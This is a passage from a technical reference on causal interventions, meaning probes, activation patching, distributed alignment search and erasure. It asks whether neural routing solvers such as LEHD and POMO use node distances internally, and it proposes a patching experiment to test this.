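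*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) illustrates the controls such a test needs. The experiment used a language model that writes out its reasoning and mentions several candidate answers along the way. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the researchers replaced its state at layer 20 with the state from just before it mentioned another candidate in the same text.

| Replacement state | Result |
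|---|---|
| From before a mention of another candidate | the model mentions that other candidate next in 70.0% of cases |
| From a random position in the same text | the same happens in 8.6% of cases |
| From before another mention of the same candidate | the original candidate stays in 98.2% of cases |
| Disturbance of equal size | practically no effect (0.3%) |

The three controls rule out the change of position and the size of the disturbance as explanations, so the patched state affects which candidate the model mentions next. But the model's final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of the patched cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without patching. It would therefore be wrong to call a candidate decoded from this state the model's decision. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers ran it after an attempt at steering gave results they could not interpret.

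In a routing solver, copying the whole embedding of node 7 from another instance would change its distance to the current node along with its position, its surroundings and, in the CVRP, its demand. A change in the route would show that node 7's embedding matters at that layer but not which property was responsible. To test a single property, the researcher has to copy only part of the vector:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + v\,v^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

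where $v$ is a direction of length 1. The embedding keeps all its other components and takes only its component along $v$ from the source.

### Distributed alignment search

A probe can supply the direction $v$, but a probe fitted to decode may pick one with no effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, fits the direction to the outcome of the intervention. It proceeds in four steps:

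1. Choose many pairs of a base and a source input, and work out the correct output for each base if it had the source's value of the property.
2. Start with a random direction and copy the component along it from source to base.
3. Measure the error between the network's new output and the correct one.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce that error, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and repeat.

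For a property that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the embedding space and copies several of the rotated coordinates at once. Emneby and colleagues used two coordinates for their small transformer because the probabilities of its three hidden states add up to one.

They also used DAS to make a null result more convincing. The least-squares probe for birth year spread its weight over many directions that had no effect individually, but a combination of them might have had one. They let DAS search all combinations of the 100 directions with the largest weights, and it found none that changed the output. Those 100 directions held only about 35 per cent of the probe's squared weight, so the search did not cover the whole probe.

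Fitting a direction to the output has a risk of its own. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned that such a patch can push activations to values that never occur naturally and activate pathways the network normally leaves dormant. A case with two entries shows how this can happen (this reference's own calculation). Suppose the first entry of a candidate's embedding is its distance $y$, which all later layers ignore. The second entry is zero for every natural input, but the later layers would subtract twice its value from the candidate's score if it ever changed. The solver doesn't use distance here. Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

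$$h' = \begin{pmatrix} y_{\text{base}} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{base}}}{2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score falls by exactly $y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{base}}$, as if the solver had subtracted the candidate's distance. If the base distance is 0.1 and the source distance is 0.5, the second entry rises from 0 to 0.2 and the score falls by 0.4. DAS would select this direction, because it searches for directions that produce these outputs when patched. Yet patching either entry alone has no effect, since later layers don't use the first and the second is zero in both inputs.

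Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even sound explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how the researchers had trained and evaluated the directions. Emneby and colleagues argue that their patches limit the risk because they copy values that a real source input has along the direction. This is not enough, because in the example with two entries the value along $v$ also comes from a real source input, and the second entry still leaves its natural range.

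The ridge probe that Emneby and colleagues trained provides a better defence against the dormant-pathway objection. A ridge probe gives no weight to a direction that never varies, so an intervention along its weights can't work by activating such a direction. In Llama-2-7B, this intervention reduced the error nearly as much as DAS did, which makes a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation for most of the effect (this reference's own argument). Testing the DAS direction on new pairs of inputs would also help, since a search over 4,096 dimensions can fit peculiarities of its training pairs. Emneby and colleagues report held-out results only for their probes' decoding errors.

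### A spatial direction in multimodal models

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probes and interventions in models that process both text and images. They asked whether these models use directions connected with vision when solving spatial problems stated only in words. In one task, navigate, a text describes a series of steps and turns, and the model must determine whether they lead back to the start. A control task is to evaluate a logical expression.

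They first computed a text-image direction $v$, the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector. Then they removed each activation's component along it while the model read a text problem:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(v^{\top} h)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, and smaller values remove part of it. The table compares the model Chameleon-7B with BAGEL, which has separate paths for understanding and for generating images.

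| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for which of the two tasks the text poses | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Probe for whether the endpoint lies ahead of or behind the start | 84% | 83% |
| Extra loss on navigate compared with the control task | 33.2 points | none (−10.9, not significant) |

The nearly perfect probes distinguish navigation problems from logic problems, which use different words, so their accuracy has little to do with space. The relevant probe is the second one, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on navigation problems alone. It decodes position about equally well in both models, compared with 67 per cent accuracy for always guessing the more common answer. Yet the intervention had a selective effect only in Chameleon-7B. Removing up to 32 directions at once from BAGEL's understanding path did not produce a selective effect either, because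 it reduced performance on the control task at least as much as on the spatial tasks.

The intervention did work in BAGEL's generation path, where the spatial tasks lost 16.8 points more than the controls. But it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat that dosage as non-selective on the external tests, so the claim that BAGEL has a purely spatial direction is weak.

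For Chameleon-7B the controls are stronger. None of 101 random directions matched the effect of the text-image direction. Removing a random direction usually takes away less of the activation, so the researchers also scaled 20 random removals to the same size as the text-image removal. Removing the text-image direction in the first eight layers lowered the navigate score by 15.2 points more than the control task score. With the scaled random removals, the navigate score fell by an average of 1.9 points less than the control task score.

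But it is not clear what the model lost. Accuracy on navigate fell from 42 to about 14 per cent, whereas guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50 per cent. A model that had lost only its information about position could still guess, so part of the fall probably came from answers in an unusable form (this reference's own argument). The text-image direction also decodes the endpoint only weakly, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who distinguish the direction that matters for the output from the ones that best encode the content.

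Random directions did reproduce another of the researchers' effects. After the removal at layer 5, they added the text-image direction back at layer 6 and recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. Random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The researchers therefore claim only that the loss is recoverable, and base their case for the text-image direction on the removal experiments.

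### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a property can fail by leaving some of it in place or by changing other properties. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that if two properties are correlated in a probe's training data, the probe partly relies on the wrong one, so erasing the probe's directions damages both. In routing, an edit meant to change distance could easily change a candidate's rank among the neighbours too.

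Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, devised a way to measure both failures. They train separate validation probes, which play no part in the intervention, and apply them to the altered embeddings. Completeness compares the validation probe's output $\hat P$ with the goal $P^*$:

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

Here $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When the intervention replaces a value, the goal is full certainty of the new one. When it removes a property, the goal is equal probability for all values, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity measures how little the validation probe's output for another property changes:

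$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the model chooses between "locks" and "lock". The goal was to change whether BERT represented the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, without changing this for the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The table shows results for four of the methods in the last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

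| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the embedding to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the classifiers' directions. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6 per cent of the time before this change and almost never after it. If BERT had only lost the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, it would have been right about half the time. The near-total reversal is what we would expect if BERT uses that information and AlterRep replaced it with the opposite value.

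Canby and colleagues take these results as a reply to the critics of causal probing. They argue that the earlier objections concerned only linear removal, and that the critics had tested whether a model could be retrained to use the property, not whether the existing model used it. But no method was reliable in all layers. The nonlinear replacements did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

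Canby and colleagues argue that removal scores poorly because no sentence corresponds to the embedding it produces. A subject in English is either singular or plural, so BERT could not have learned a neutral embedding from examples. Routing has the same problem, because every candidate is at some distance. This also makes the completeness scores for removal harder to trust. A validation probe trained on normal embeddings may make a confident prediction for an unfamiliar one even when the property is gone, and Canby and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result.

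For LEHD, a researcher could measure completeness with a second distance probe fitted on other instances, and could measure selectivity with probes for the distance to the first node and for how crowded the surroundings are (this reference's own proposal). Since a probe on the first decoder layer has a typical error of 0.006, it would detect even a slightly incomplete edit.

### Positive and null results

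A null result should be reported with the size of the effect the experiment could have missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) does this for a language model in which a probe detected with perfect accuracy whether a statement was true. The researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction in 1,000 episodes per setting, and the model never told the truth. This puts the rate of truth-telling after steering below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate was also zero before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. Steering away from the truth would have left the rate at zero whether or not the model used the direction.

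A null result can also come from a badly estimated direction. In the larger model Chameleon-30B, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the text-image direction in 19 combinations of layer and strength and found no effect. They then re-estimated the direction from real images passed through the model's own image encoder. Removing the new direction from the middle layers lowered accuracy on the navigate task by 33.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the control task.

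Later layers may also restore the erased information. If a researcher erases distance after LEHD's first decoder layer, the second layer can attend to the current node and recompute the distance from the two nodes' positions. The route would then hardly change, even if the solver depends on distance throughout. Repeating the erasure after every layer would test for this (this reference's own argument).

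| Method | What a predicted change in the output supports | What no change supports |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure by INLP or LEACE | later layers need something in the removed directions; with random and restoration controls, probably the property itself | later layers don't need the linearly decodable form at this point; they may use a nonlinear form or compute the property again |
| Editing along a probe's direction | this direction affects the output as the property would | this direction has no detectable effect; another one may |
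| Patching a whole embedding | this embedding matters to the output at this layer, through one or more unknown properties | nothing that differs between the two embeddings matters here on its own |
| Distributed alignment search | some direction can control the output as the property would; a dormant pathway remains to be excluded | the search found no such direction; it may have failed, or the property may need more dimensions |

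Routing makes clean replacements easier because researchers can create a source instance by moving one node. In the example at the start, suppose nodes 7 and 12 are 0.05 apart. Node 7 then can't be more than 0.15 from node 3, so editing that distance to 0.30 would encode a map that cannot exist. If the researcher instead moves node 7 in a copy of the instance and patches in its new embedding, that embedding at least comes from a possible map, although the other embeddings still reflect the old position. This reference proposes moving node 7 along a circle centered on the first node, which changes its distance to the current node but not its distance to the first node.

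## Tests of use in routing solvers

Two groups have changed the internal representations of trained routing solvers and measured the effect on the solvers' routes. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to choose single entries in LEHD's last layer and deleted them. Askari and colleagues replaced or shifted the embeddings of whole nodes. Neither group changed only the representation of a candidate's distance to the current node, so whether a solver uses that distance remains untested.

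### Coefficient significance probing

Zhang and colleagues call their selection method coefficient significance probing. It starts with a linear probe on the embeddings of the current node and a candidate, which together have 256 dimensions. The method ranks the dimensions by the absolute size of their probe weights and tests whether each weight is larger than chance would produce if the true weight were zero. With 256 tests at the 5 per cent level, about 13 weights would pass by chance alone (this reference's own calculation), so the researchers apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the dimensions that pass. They then repeat the analysis on larger instances to see whether the same dimensions rank highest.

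The table shows the five dimensions with the largest weights for solvers trained on 20-node instances. A "c" marks a dimension of the current node, and all others belong to the candidate.

| Solver and probe | On 20-node instances | On 100-node instances |
|---|---|---|
| LEHD, distance | 31, 69, 64, 97, 30 | 31, 69, 118, 25, 98 |
| LEHD, optimal edge | 31, 97, 25, 85, 118c | 31, 97, 126, 30, 42 |
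| Attention Model, distance | 54, 41, 101c, 95, 124 | 86, 34c, 22, 54c, 21 |
| Attention Model, optimal edge | 34c, 61, 55, 109, 106 | 41, 34, 106, 70, 54 |
| POMO, distance | 89c, 89, 107c, 70, 83 | 89, 80c, 89c, 104c, 24 |
| POMO, optimal edge | 53, 89, 62, 110, 7 | 125, 86, 70, 121, 82 |

LEHD keeps the same top two dimensions for each probe, in the same order, while the other two solvers mostly do not. Zhang and colleagues take this as direct evidence that LEHD generalises to larger instances because it keeps each kind of knowledge in fixed dimensions, whereas that knowledge becomes disorganised in the other solvers.

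The full table supports this less clearly than the top two places alone. For distance, two of the top five dimensions recur at 100 nodes in both POMO and LEHD, although POMO generalises far worse. On the CVRP, four of the Attention Model's top five dimensions for the sum of demands recur on larger instances, while none of LEHD's top five for shared routes do. Whether the same dimensions recur may therefore depend as much on how directly a solver encodes a property as on how well the solver generalises.

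The weights are also unstable under small changes to the problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Attention Model on 21 nodes instead of 20, only two of its top five dimensions for distance recurred, and the weight on one of these, dimension 101 of the current node, changed from −0.085 to +0.080. Many dimensions of that solver probably carry overlapping information, so the probe can divide the weight among them in many ways that predict almost equally well. This is more likely than one extra node reversing the role of a dimension (this reference's own argument). The same overlap could cause much of the disorder at 100 nodes.

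A weight's size also depends on the scale of its dimension. In LEHD, fewer than 20 dimensions have strong activations, often with values in the tens, whereas all values in the other two solvers stay below 4. A dimension that varies ten times as much needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount, so ranking by weight alone favours dimensions that vary little. Multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation would correct for this (this reference's own argument). Corrected weights can still be misleading, as the example of distance and demand showed, so the ranking also needs support from an intervention.

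### Removing dimensions from LEHD's last layer

Zhang and colleagues tested dimensions 31 and 97, the top pair for the optimal-edge probe, in an LEHD solver trained on 100-node instances. They changed the last-layer embeddings just before the solver computed its scores, setting the two dimensions to zero in one experiment and keeping only those two in the other.

| 100-node TSP | Optimality gap |
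|---|---|
| All 128 dimensions | 0.57% |
| Without 31 | 0.90% |
| Without 97 | 1.80% |
| Without 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
| Without 98 and 126 | 0.62% |
| Only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Only 7 and 78 | 384.19% |

Removing both dimensions makes the tours much worse than those of the nearest-neighbour rule, whose gap is about 25 per cent. The tours are still far better than random ones, which would be about 570 per cent too long (this reference's own calculation), so the other 126 dimensions contain some coarse guidance. Two dimensions are almost enough on larger instances too. With 1,000 nodes, the gap is 3.56 per cent with only dimensions 31 and 97, and 3.17 per cent with all 128.

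LEHD's linear output step explains most of this pattern. Dimension k adds one term to candidate j's score, its output weight $w_k$ times its value $h_{jk}$, and setting the dimension to zero removes that term. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so removing the term changes the output only if the term differs between candidates. A dimension whose value is large but nearly the same for every candidate can be removed without harm. This may be why removing dimension 98, which Zhang and colleagues chose for its large activations, raised the gap only to 0.59 per cent.

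The small effect of removing either key dimension alone suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other. In an example constructed for this reference, three candidates have preferences 2, 1.8 and 0.5, and one dimension stores each preference while the other stores its negative. With output weights 3 and −3, the scores are 12, 10.8 and 3. Removing one dimension halves them to 6, 5.4 and 1.5, so the same candidate still wins. If both are removed, the choice depends on the remaining dimensions. The real dimensions need not be such exact copies, because a greedy solver makes the same choice as long as the best candidate still scores highest.

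Most of the effect in the second experiment may come from dimension 97. Pairing it with 32 instead of 31 makes the result only 0.10 percentage points worse, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a run with 97 alone. They tried three of the 8,127 other pairs, so other good pairs may exist.

### The solver's score and distance

The ablations show that LEHD uses dimensions 31 and 97, but not that it uses distance. The distance probe's top two dimensions were 31 and 69. Removing 31, which has by far the largest weight in that probe, raised the gap by only a third of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues never removed 69 by itself, but when they removed it along with 125 other dimensions, keeping only 31 and 97, the gap rose only to 0.65 per cent.

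Removing dimension 69 alone would not settle the question, because no experiment on this layer can separate distance from the solver's preference. After the last layer, the solver uses a candidate's embedding only to compute its score. The solver no longer uses any distance information in directions that do not affect the score, and changing distance information in the direction that does would also change the score (this reference's own argument). Every solver with a linear output layer has one direction whose removal destroys its routes. In LEHD, that direction runs mostly along two dimensions. A researcher could find them without a probe by multiplying each output weight $w_k$ by how much dimension $k$ varies between candidates.

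The signs of the probes' weights are weak evidence that the two probes recover different information. Preference generally falls as distance grows, so if both probes recovered only preference, their weights on a given dimension would have opposite signs. On 20-node instances, however, both the distance probe and the optimal-edge probe give dimension 31 a positive weight and dimension 97 a negative one. Such weights can be unstable, so this result justifies little more than testing the two properties separately at an earlier layer.

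### A penalty for sparse embeddings

Since LEHD can work with so few dimensions, Zhang and colleagues tried to encourage it to do so in training. They added a penalty that pushes the last layer's entries towards zero, trained on 100-node instances, and measured the gap on other data. TSPLib is a public collection of benchmark instances with less regular layouts.

| Strength of the penalty | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 1,000 nodes | TSPLib |
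|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 0.86% | 3.17% | 5.26% |
| 0.000001 | 0.58% | 0.88% | 2.87% | 4.94% |
| 0.00001 | 0.57% | 0.86% | 2.93% | 4.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.57% | 0.73% | 2.97% | 5.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.57% | 0.82% | 3.05% | 8.61% |

All four penalties improved the results on 1,000 nodes, and three improved those on TSPLib, but in both cases the gain shrank as the penalty grew. If sparser embeddings caused the improvement, a stronger penalty should help more, at least at first. The strongest penalty made TSPLib tours much worse without any loss on 100-node instances, so results on the training distribution would not have revealed the damage. The table gives one figure per setting, and retraining the same solver with another random seed might change the gap by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Even a reliable gain would show only that the penalty is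 useful in training and would not identify which property the two dimensions contain.

### Replacing and steering whole nodes

Askari and colleagues intervene before the last layer, which avoids the difficulty with LEHD's output step. They describe their study as the first to use causal interventions to explain these solvers' decisions, although Zhang and colleagues' ablations are also interventions, but simpler.

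The first experiment replaced the encoder's embedding of the current node with an average over many instances at the same step, and measured how far the probability of the originally chosen next node fell. It then did the same for the start node. LEHD depends strongly on the current node for its immediate choice, while the start node has a broader influence on the rest of the route. The first result confirms that LEHD uses the current node's location in some form, as any competent solver must, because the best next stop depends on where the route has reached. Averaging the embedding removes both the distance and the direction to every candidate, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

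The second experiment separates distance from direction, though only for the start node. The researchers replaced the start node's embedding with that of a node the route had already visited, called the donor. They chose donors in three ways:

- at the largest possible angle from the start node, whatever the distance
- at the largest possible angle but a similar distance
- at a similar angle but a different distance

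They conclude that LEHD uses the start node's angular position relative to the current node. They say it visits distant groups of nodes first and leaves those near the start for later, which makes the return leg shorter. Of these tests, this one comes closest to isolating a geometric property, but the donor's embedding may still differ in other ways, since even a single attention layer adds information about a node's surroundings. The experiment also concerns the return to the start rather than the length of the next leg.

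The third experiment steers LEHD with probes. Askari and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict which node the solver would choose several steps later. At a given step, they forced the solver to take its second choice instead of its first, let it continue, and noted which nodes it visited at steps 2 to 5 of this alternative route. Then they returned to the original step and pushed the embedding of each of those nodes along the direction of the matching probe, far enough to raise the probe's output by 5 on 100-node instances.

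If LEHD plans ahead, making the later nodes look like part of its plan should move its immediate preference from $a$ towards $a'$. The researchers measured how much the difference between the scores of $a$ and $a'$ changed, and compared this with the changes caused by pushes of equal size in random directions and by pushes to nodes from other future steps. They report that the results support the idea that future nodes influence LEHD's present choice.

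The intervention does not directly edit the embeddings of $a$ and $a'$, and LEHD's output layer scores each candidate separately. Any change in their scores must therefore have come through attention in a later layer, so the steering cannot have only edited the output (this reference's own argument). A test of distance could use the same idea, but these probes predict the solver's own future moves, and a node may be part of the plan for many reasons besides its distance.

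Narad and colleagues list similar tests as future work for the features their sparse autoencoder found in an Attention Model. They propose switching a feature on or off and checking whether the next-node probabilities and tour length change as predicted.

### Solvers that receive distances directly

Solvers that receive distances as an input provide a different kind of evidence. Two early examples date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues write that *Distance-aware attention reshaping*, by Wang, Jia and colleagues, used distance to adjust a solver's output, and that Zhou, Lin and colleagues built distance into the attention layers. Three papers from 2026 measure the gains from related changes.

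Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, address routing problems with asymmetric travel costs. The input is a table of costs $D$, which they compress with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of smaller ones:

$$D \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

Each node's initial embedding comes from its row in $U_k\sqrt{\Sigma_k}$, which describes outgoing trips, and its row in $V_k\sqrt{\Sigma_k}$, which describes incoming ones. With k = 10, this keeps about 85 per cent of the information in the table. RADAR also replaces the softmax in attention with Sinkhorn normalisation, which alternately rescales the columns and rows of the weight table, so that the weight from node i to node j also reflects how much the other nodes attend to j.

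Adding both Sinkhorn normalisation and the decomposition reduced the gap on 100-node instances of the asymmetric TSP from 2.08 to 0.72 per cent, and on 1,000-node instances from 38.64 to 4.13 per cent. On the 1,000-node instances, Sinkhorn normalisation alone reduced the gap to 7.24 per cent, and the decomposition alone reduced it to 22.89 per cent. The solver with neither change already received the full cost table in its attention layers, and Sinkhorn normalisation supplies no additional costs. The gains therefore come from how the solver processes distances rather than from access to them.

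Hua, Berto and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing*, study solvers that start from a complete set of routes and improve it. Such a solver needs a positional encoding, extra numbers that describe where each node stands in its current route. The usual encoding counts stops. Hua and colleagues instead use the distance travelled so far, $d_i$, as a share of the route's total length $d_L$:

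$$\hat d_i = 2\pi\,\frac{d_i}{d_L}$$

The encoding consists of sines and cosines of this angle at several frequencies. The depot receives the same code at the start and end of the route, because both correspond to a full turn. A second encoding gives each customer's direction from the depot. Hua and colleagues trained the same network from scratch with each of 13 encodings and once without any.

They also measured how closely the differences between two nodes' codes follow the distance travelled between the nodes, and report that encodings that score well on such measures lead to better routes. On the 100-customer CVRP, ranking the encodings by score and by route quality gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.98 (this reference's own calculation). They infer that the network can use the information in the encoding. This is better evidence than a probe score because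 they varied the input and observed the effect on the routes. But the encodings differ in more than distance, and encoding direction alone worked nearly as well as encoding distance travelled.

Encío, Fuertes and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Routing by Encoding Distance via Relative Positional Encoding*, work on the team orienteering problem, in which several vehicles with limited travel budgets collect as much reward as they can. They add a table $B$, computed from the nodes' coordinates, to the attention scores:

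$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right)V$$

The tests used three distance measures and cosine similarity, which is not a distance. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two nodes from the origin, so it treats two nodes on the same ray as identical however far apart they are. It gave the best result of the four on 100-node instances.

| Change | Problem | Gap before | Gap after |
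|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: decomposition and Sinkhorn | asymmetric TSP, 100 nodes | 2.08% | 0.72% |
| Hua and colleagues: distance travelled instead of stop count | CVRP, 100 customers | 5.58% | 1.48% |
| Hua and colleagues: direction from the depot instead of stop count | CVRP, 100 customers | 5.58% | 1.67% |
| Encío and colleagues: straight-line distance in attention | team orienteering, 100 nodes | 2.12% | 0.88% |
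| Encío and colleagues: cosine similarity in attention | team orienteering, 100 nodes | 2.12% | 0.00% |

Gaps from different papers are not comparable because each paper measures them against its own reference. Encío and colleagues use the best method in their comparison as the reference, so the 0.00 per cent gap means only that no other method there collected more reward.

Zhang and colleagues cite Santana, Lodi and Vidal (2023), *Neural networks for local search and crossover in vehicle routing: a possible overkill?*, as finding that graph networks improved only minimally on traditional distance-based methods. A simple distance rule could therefore nearly replace the network for the tasks in that study. The network may have learned to rank nodes mainly by distance, or it may have reached similar rankings in another way. Comparing the results of the rule and the network cannot show which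 happened, because the two would perform alike in either case.

### Why a gain from added distance says little about the original solver

A solver that receives distances as input is a new network with new weights, so an improvement is ambiguous evidence about the original. The original may have failed to compute accurate distances. It may have computed them well, but with layers that the new network can use for something else. Or it may have relied on another strategy, such as the sweeping motion that Askari and colleagues saw in POMO, and the new input made a distance-based strategy easier to learn. The absence of a gain would be just as ambiguous, since the original may already have had good distances, or distances may not help (this reference's own argument).

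For points in the plane, the coordinates already determine the added distances, as Yi and colleagues also note. The encoding by direction from the depot can also be computed from the network's input coordinates with a simple formula, yet it made a large difference because it made the information easier for the network to extract.

An experiment could test whether the new solver uses its distance input (this reference's own proposal). After training the solver with correct distances, the researcher would give it false ones for a few pairs and leave the coordinates unchanged. If the route changes as expected from the false distances, the solver uses that input. This experiment would not work for POMO or LEHD, which have no distance input, so a test of those solvers has to make the change inside the network.

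### One distance cannot change alone

An ideal test would change only the distance between the current node and one candidate, but this is impossible because the distances between nodes are not independent. An instance with n nodes has 2n coordinates and n(n − 1)/2 distances, so 100 nodes have 200 coordinates and 4,950 distances. Shifting the whole map horizontally or vertically, or rotating it, leaves every distance the same. Subtracting these three movements from the 200 coordinates leaves only 197 independent ways for the 4,950 distances to vary (this reference's own calculation).

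A node's distances to three other nodes that do not lie on one line fix its position. If node 7 keeps its distances to nodes 12, 15 and 20, it cannot move, so its distance to node 3 cannot change either. Moving it changes its distances to nearly all of the other 99 nodes. The distances constrain each other even near the end of a tour, when LEHD's decoder receives only the current node, the first node and two candidates. There are six distances between these four nodes, but only five can vary independently (this reference's own calculation).

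An experimenter therefore has two imperfect options. Moving the node produces a real instance but changes many distances, along with the node's direction, its neighbours and perhaps the optimal tour. Editing only one distance inside the network isolates the property, but the resulting set of distances could not occur on any map, and a solver might react to that contradiction instead of to the edited distance.

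Using both options on the same node with a small move reduces the problem. No distance can change by more than the length of the move, so a move of 0.03 limits every contradiction to at most 0.03. A move of that length is still about five times the typical error of the distance probe on LEHD's first decoder layer for 20-node instances (this reference's own calculation).

### A patching test for distance

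*Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (2026) used a partial patch of the kind this test requires, though "routing" there means which of several solution methods a transformer follows. The experiment paired inputs that call for different methods and copied between them only the part of the activations that lies in the subspace identified by a probe. The output switched to the intended method in 73.8 per cent of cases, and answer quality stayed at 96.7 per cent of its original level. Patches from random inputs and from inputs with the same or the wrong method served as controls.

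The following version for LEHD is this reference's own proposal. It uses the embeddings after the first decoder layer, where distance to the current node is easiest to decode and five layers remain before the output.

1. Fit the distance direction on separate instances. Use a probe with a penalty on large weights, and choose the penalty by the effect of interventions. Call the direction $v$ and give it length 1.
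2. Run LEHD on a new instance until the route ends at some node, say node 3. Record the probability that it goes to candidate 7 next.
3. Copy the instance and move node 7 slightly farther from node 3, at a constant distance from the first node. Encode the copy again, keep the same partial route, and record the new probability. This is the effect of the full move.
4. Return to the original instance. Replace only the part of node 7's embedding that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part from the copy, and run the remaining layers.
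5. Repeat the last step with the whole embedding of node 7, and with many random directions. Scale each random change to the same length as the change along $v$.
6. Express every result as a share of the full move's effect. With $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing node 7, the share is

$$S = \frac{L_{\text{patch}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{moved}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

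7. Average over many instances, and repeat with moves towards node 3, which should raise the probability.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Run (invented example) | Probability of node 7 | L | Share S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Full move | 0.20 | −1.39 | 1 |
| Whole embedding of node 7 patched | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.85 |
| Distance direction patched | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.71 |
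| Random direction patched | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

A consistent result like this would be strong evidence that LEHD uses distance in the form the probe found, because most of the node 7 embedding's contribution to the change would pass through the distance direction, and random changes of the same size would have almost no effect. The whole-embedding patch falls short of 1 because the full move also changes the other nodes' embeddings.

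If the share were near zero for the distance direction but high for the whole embedding, LEHD would be using something about node 7 other than its distance. If both shares were low, the effect might pass through other nodes' embeddings, or later layers might recompute the distance from the positions. The researcher would then need to patch several layers at once before concluding that LEHD doesn't use distance.

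The test also needs a control for the solver's preference, because a direction that encodes how attractive node 7 is as the next stop would produce the same table. One control is to move node 7 in a circle around node 3. Its distance to node 3 stays the same, but its neighbours and its place in a good tour change, so the solver's preference often changes too. If the probe's direction $v$ encodes only distance, the component along $v$ should barely change, and patching that component should have no effect. If patching it reproduces the change in preference, $v$ encodes more than distance.

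The test doesn't transfer directly to the Attention Model and POMO. Both compute their node embeddings before the route begins, and the decoder then relates the candidates to the current node in two steps. It first attends over the nodes, using a context that includes the current node, and condenses the result into a single query. It then scores each candidate by multiplying the query by that candidate's key. The attention weights in the first step may depend on distance, but the decoder uses them only to form the query and does not update the candidates' embeddings. A researcher could patch a node's position in these solvers and show that they use it, but no candidate's embedding contains a separate distance to the current node that could be patched in the same way.

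Solvers that receive a cost table allow a simpler test, in which a researcher changes one entry and leaves the rest alone. In RADAR, even this change would spread to other nodes' initial embeddings, because the decomposition computes each one from the whole table. The changed cost can also contradict the others, for example if the direct trip from node 3 to node 7 now costs more than going through node 12. In *Beyond Solving*, a study of real road networks, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) point out that an actual road closure usually changes many costs at once. Their edge-forbidding task changes a single pair, but only in the problem they re-solve to get the correct answer. The solver's embeddings still come from the original instance, so the task does not test whether the solver uses that pair's cost.
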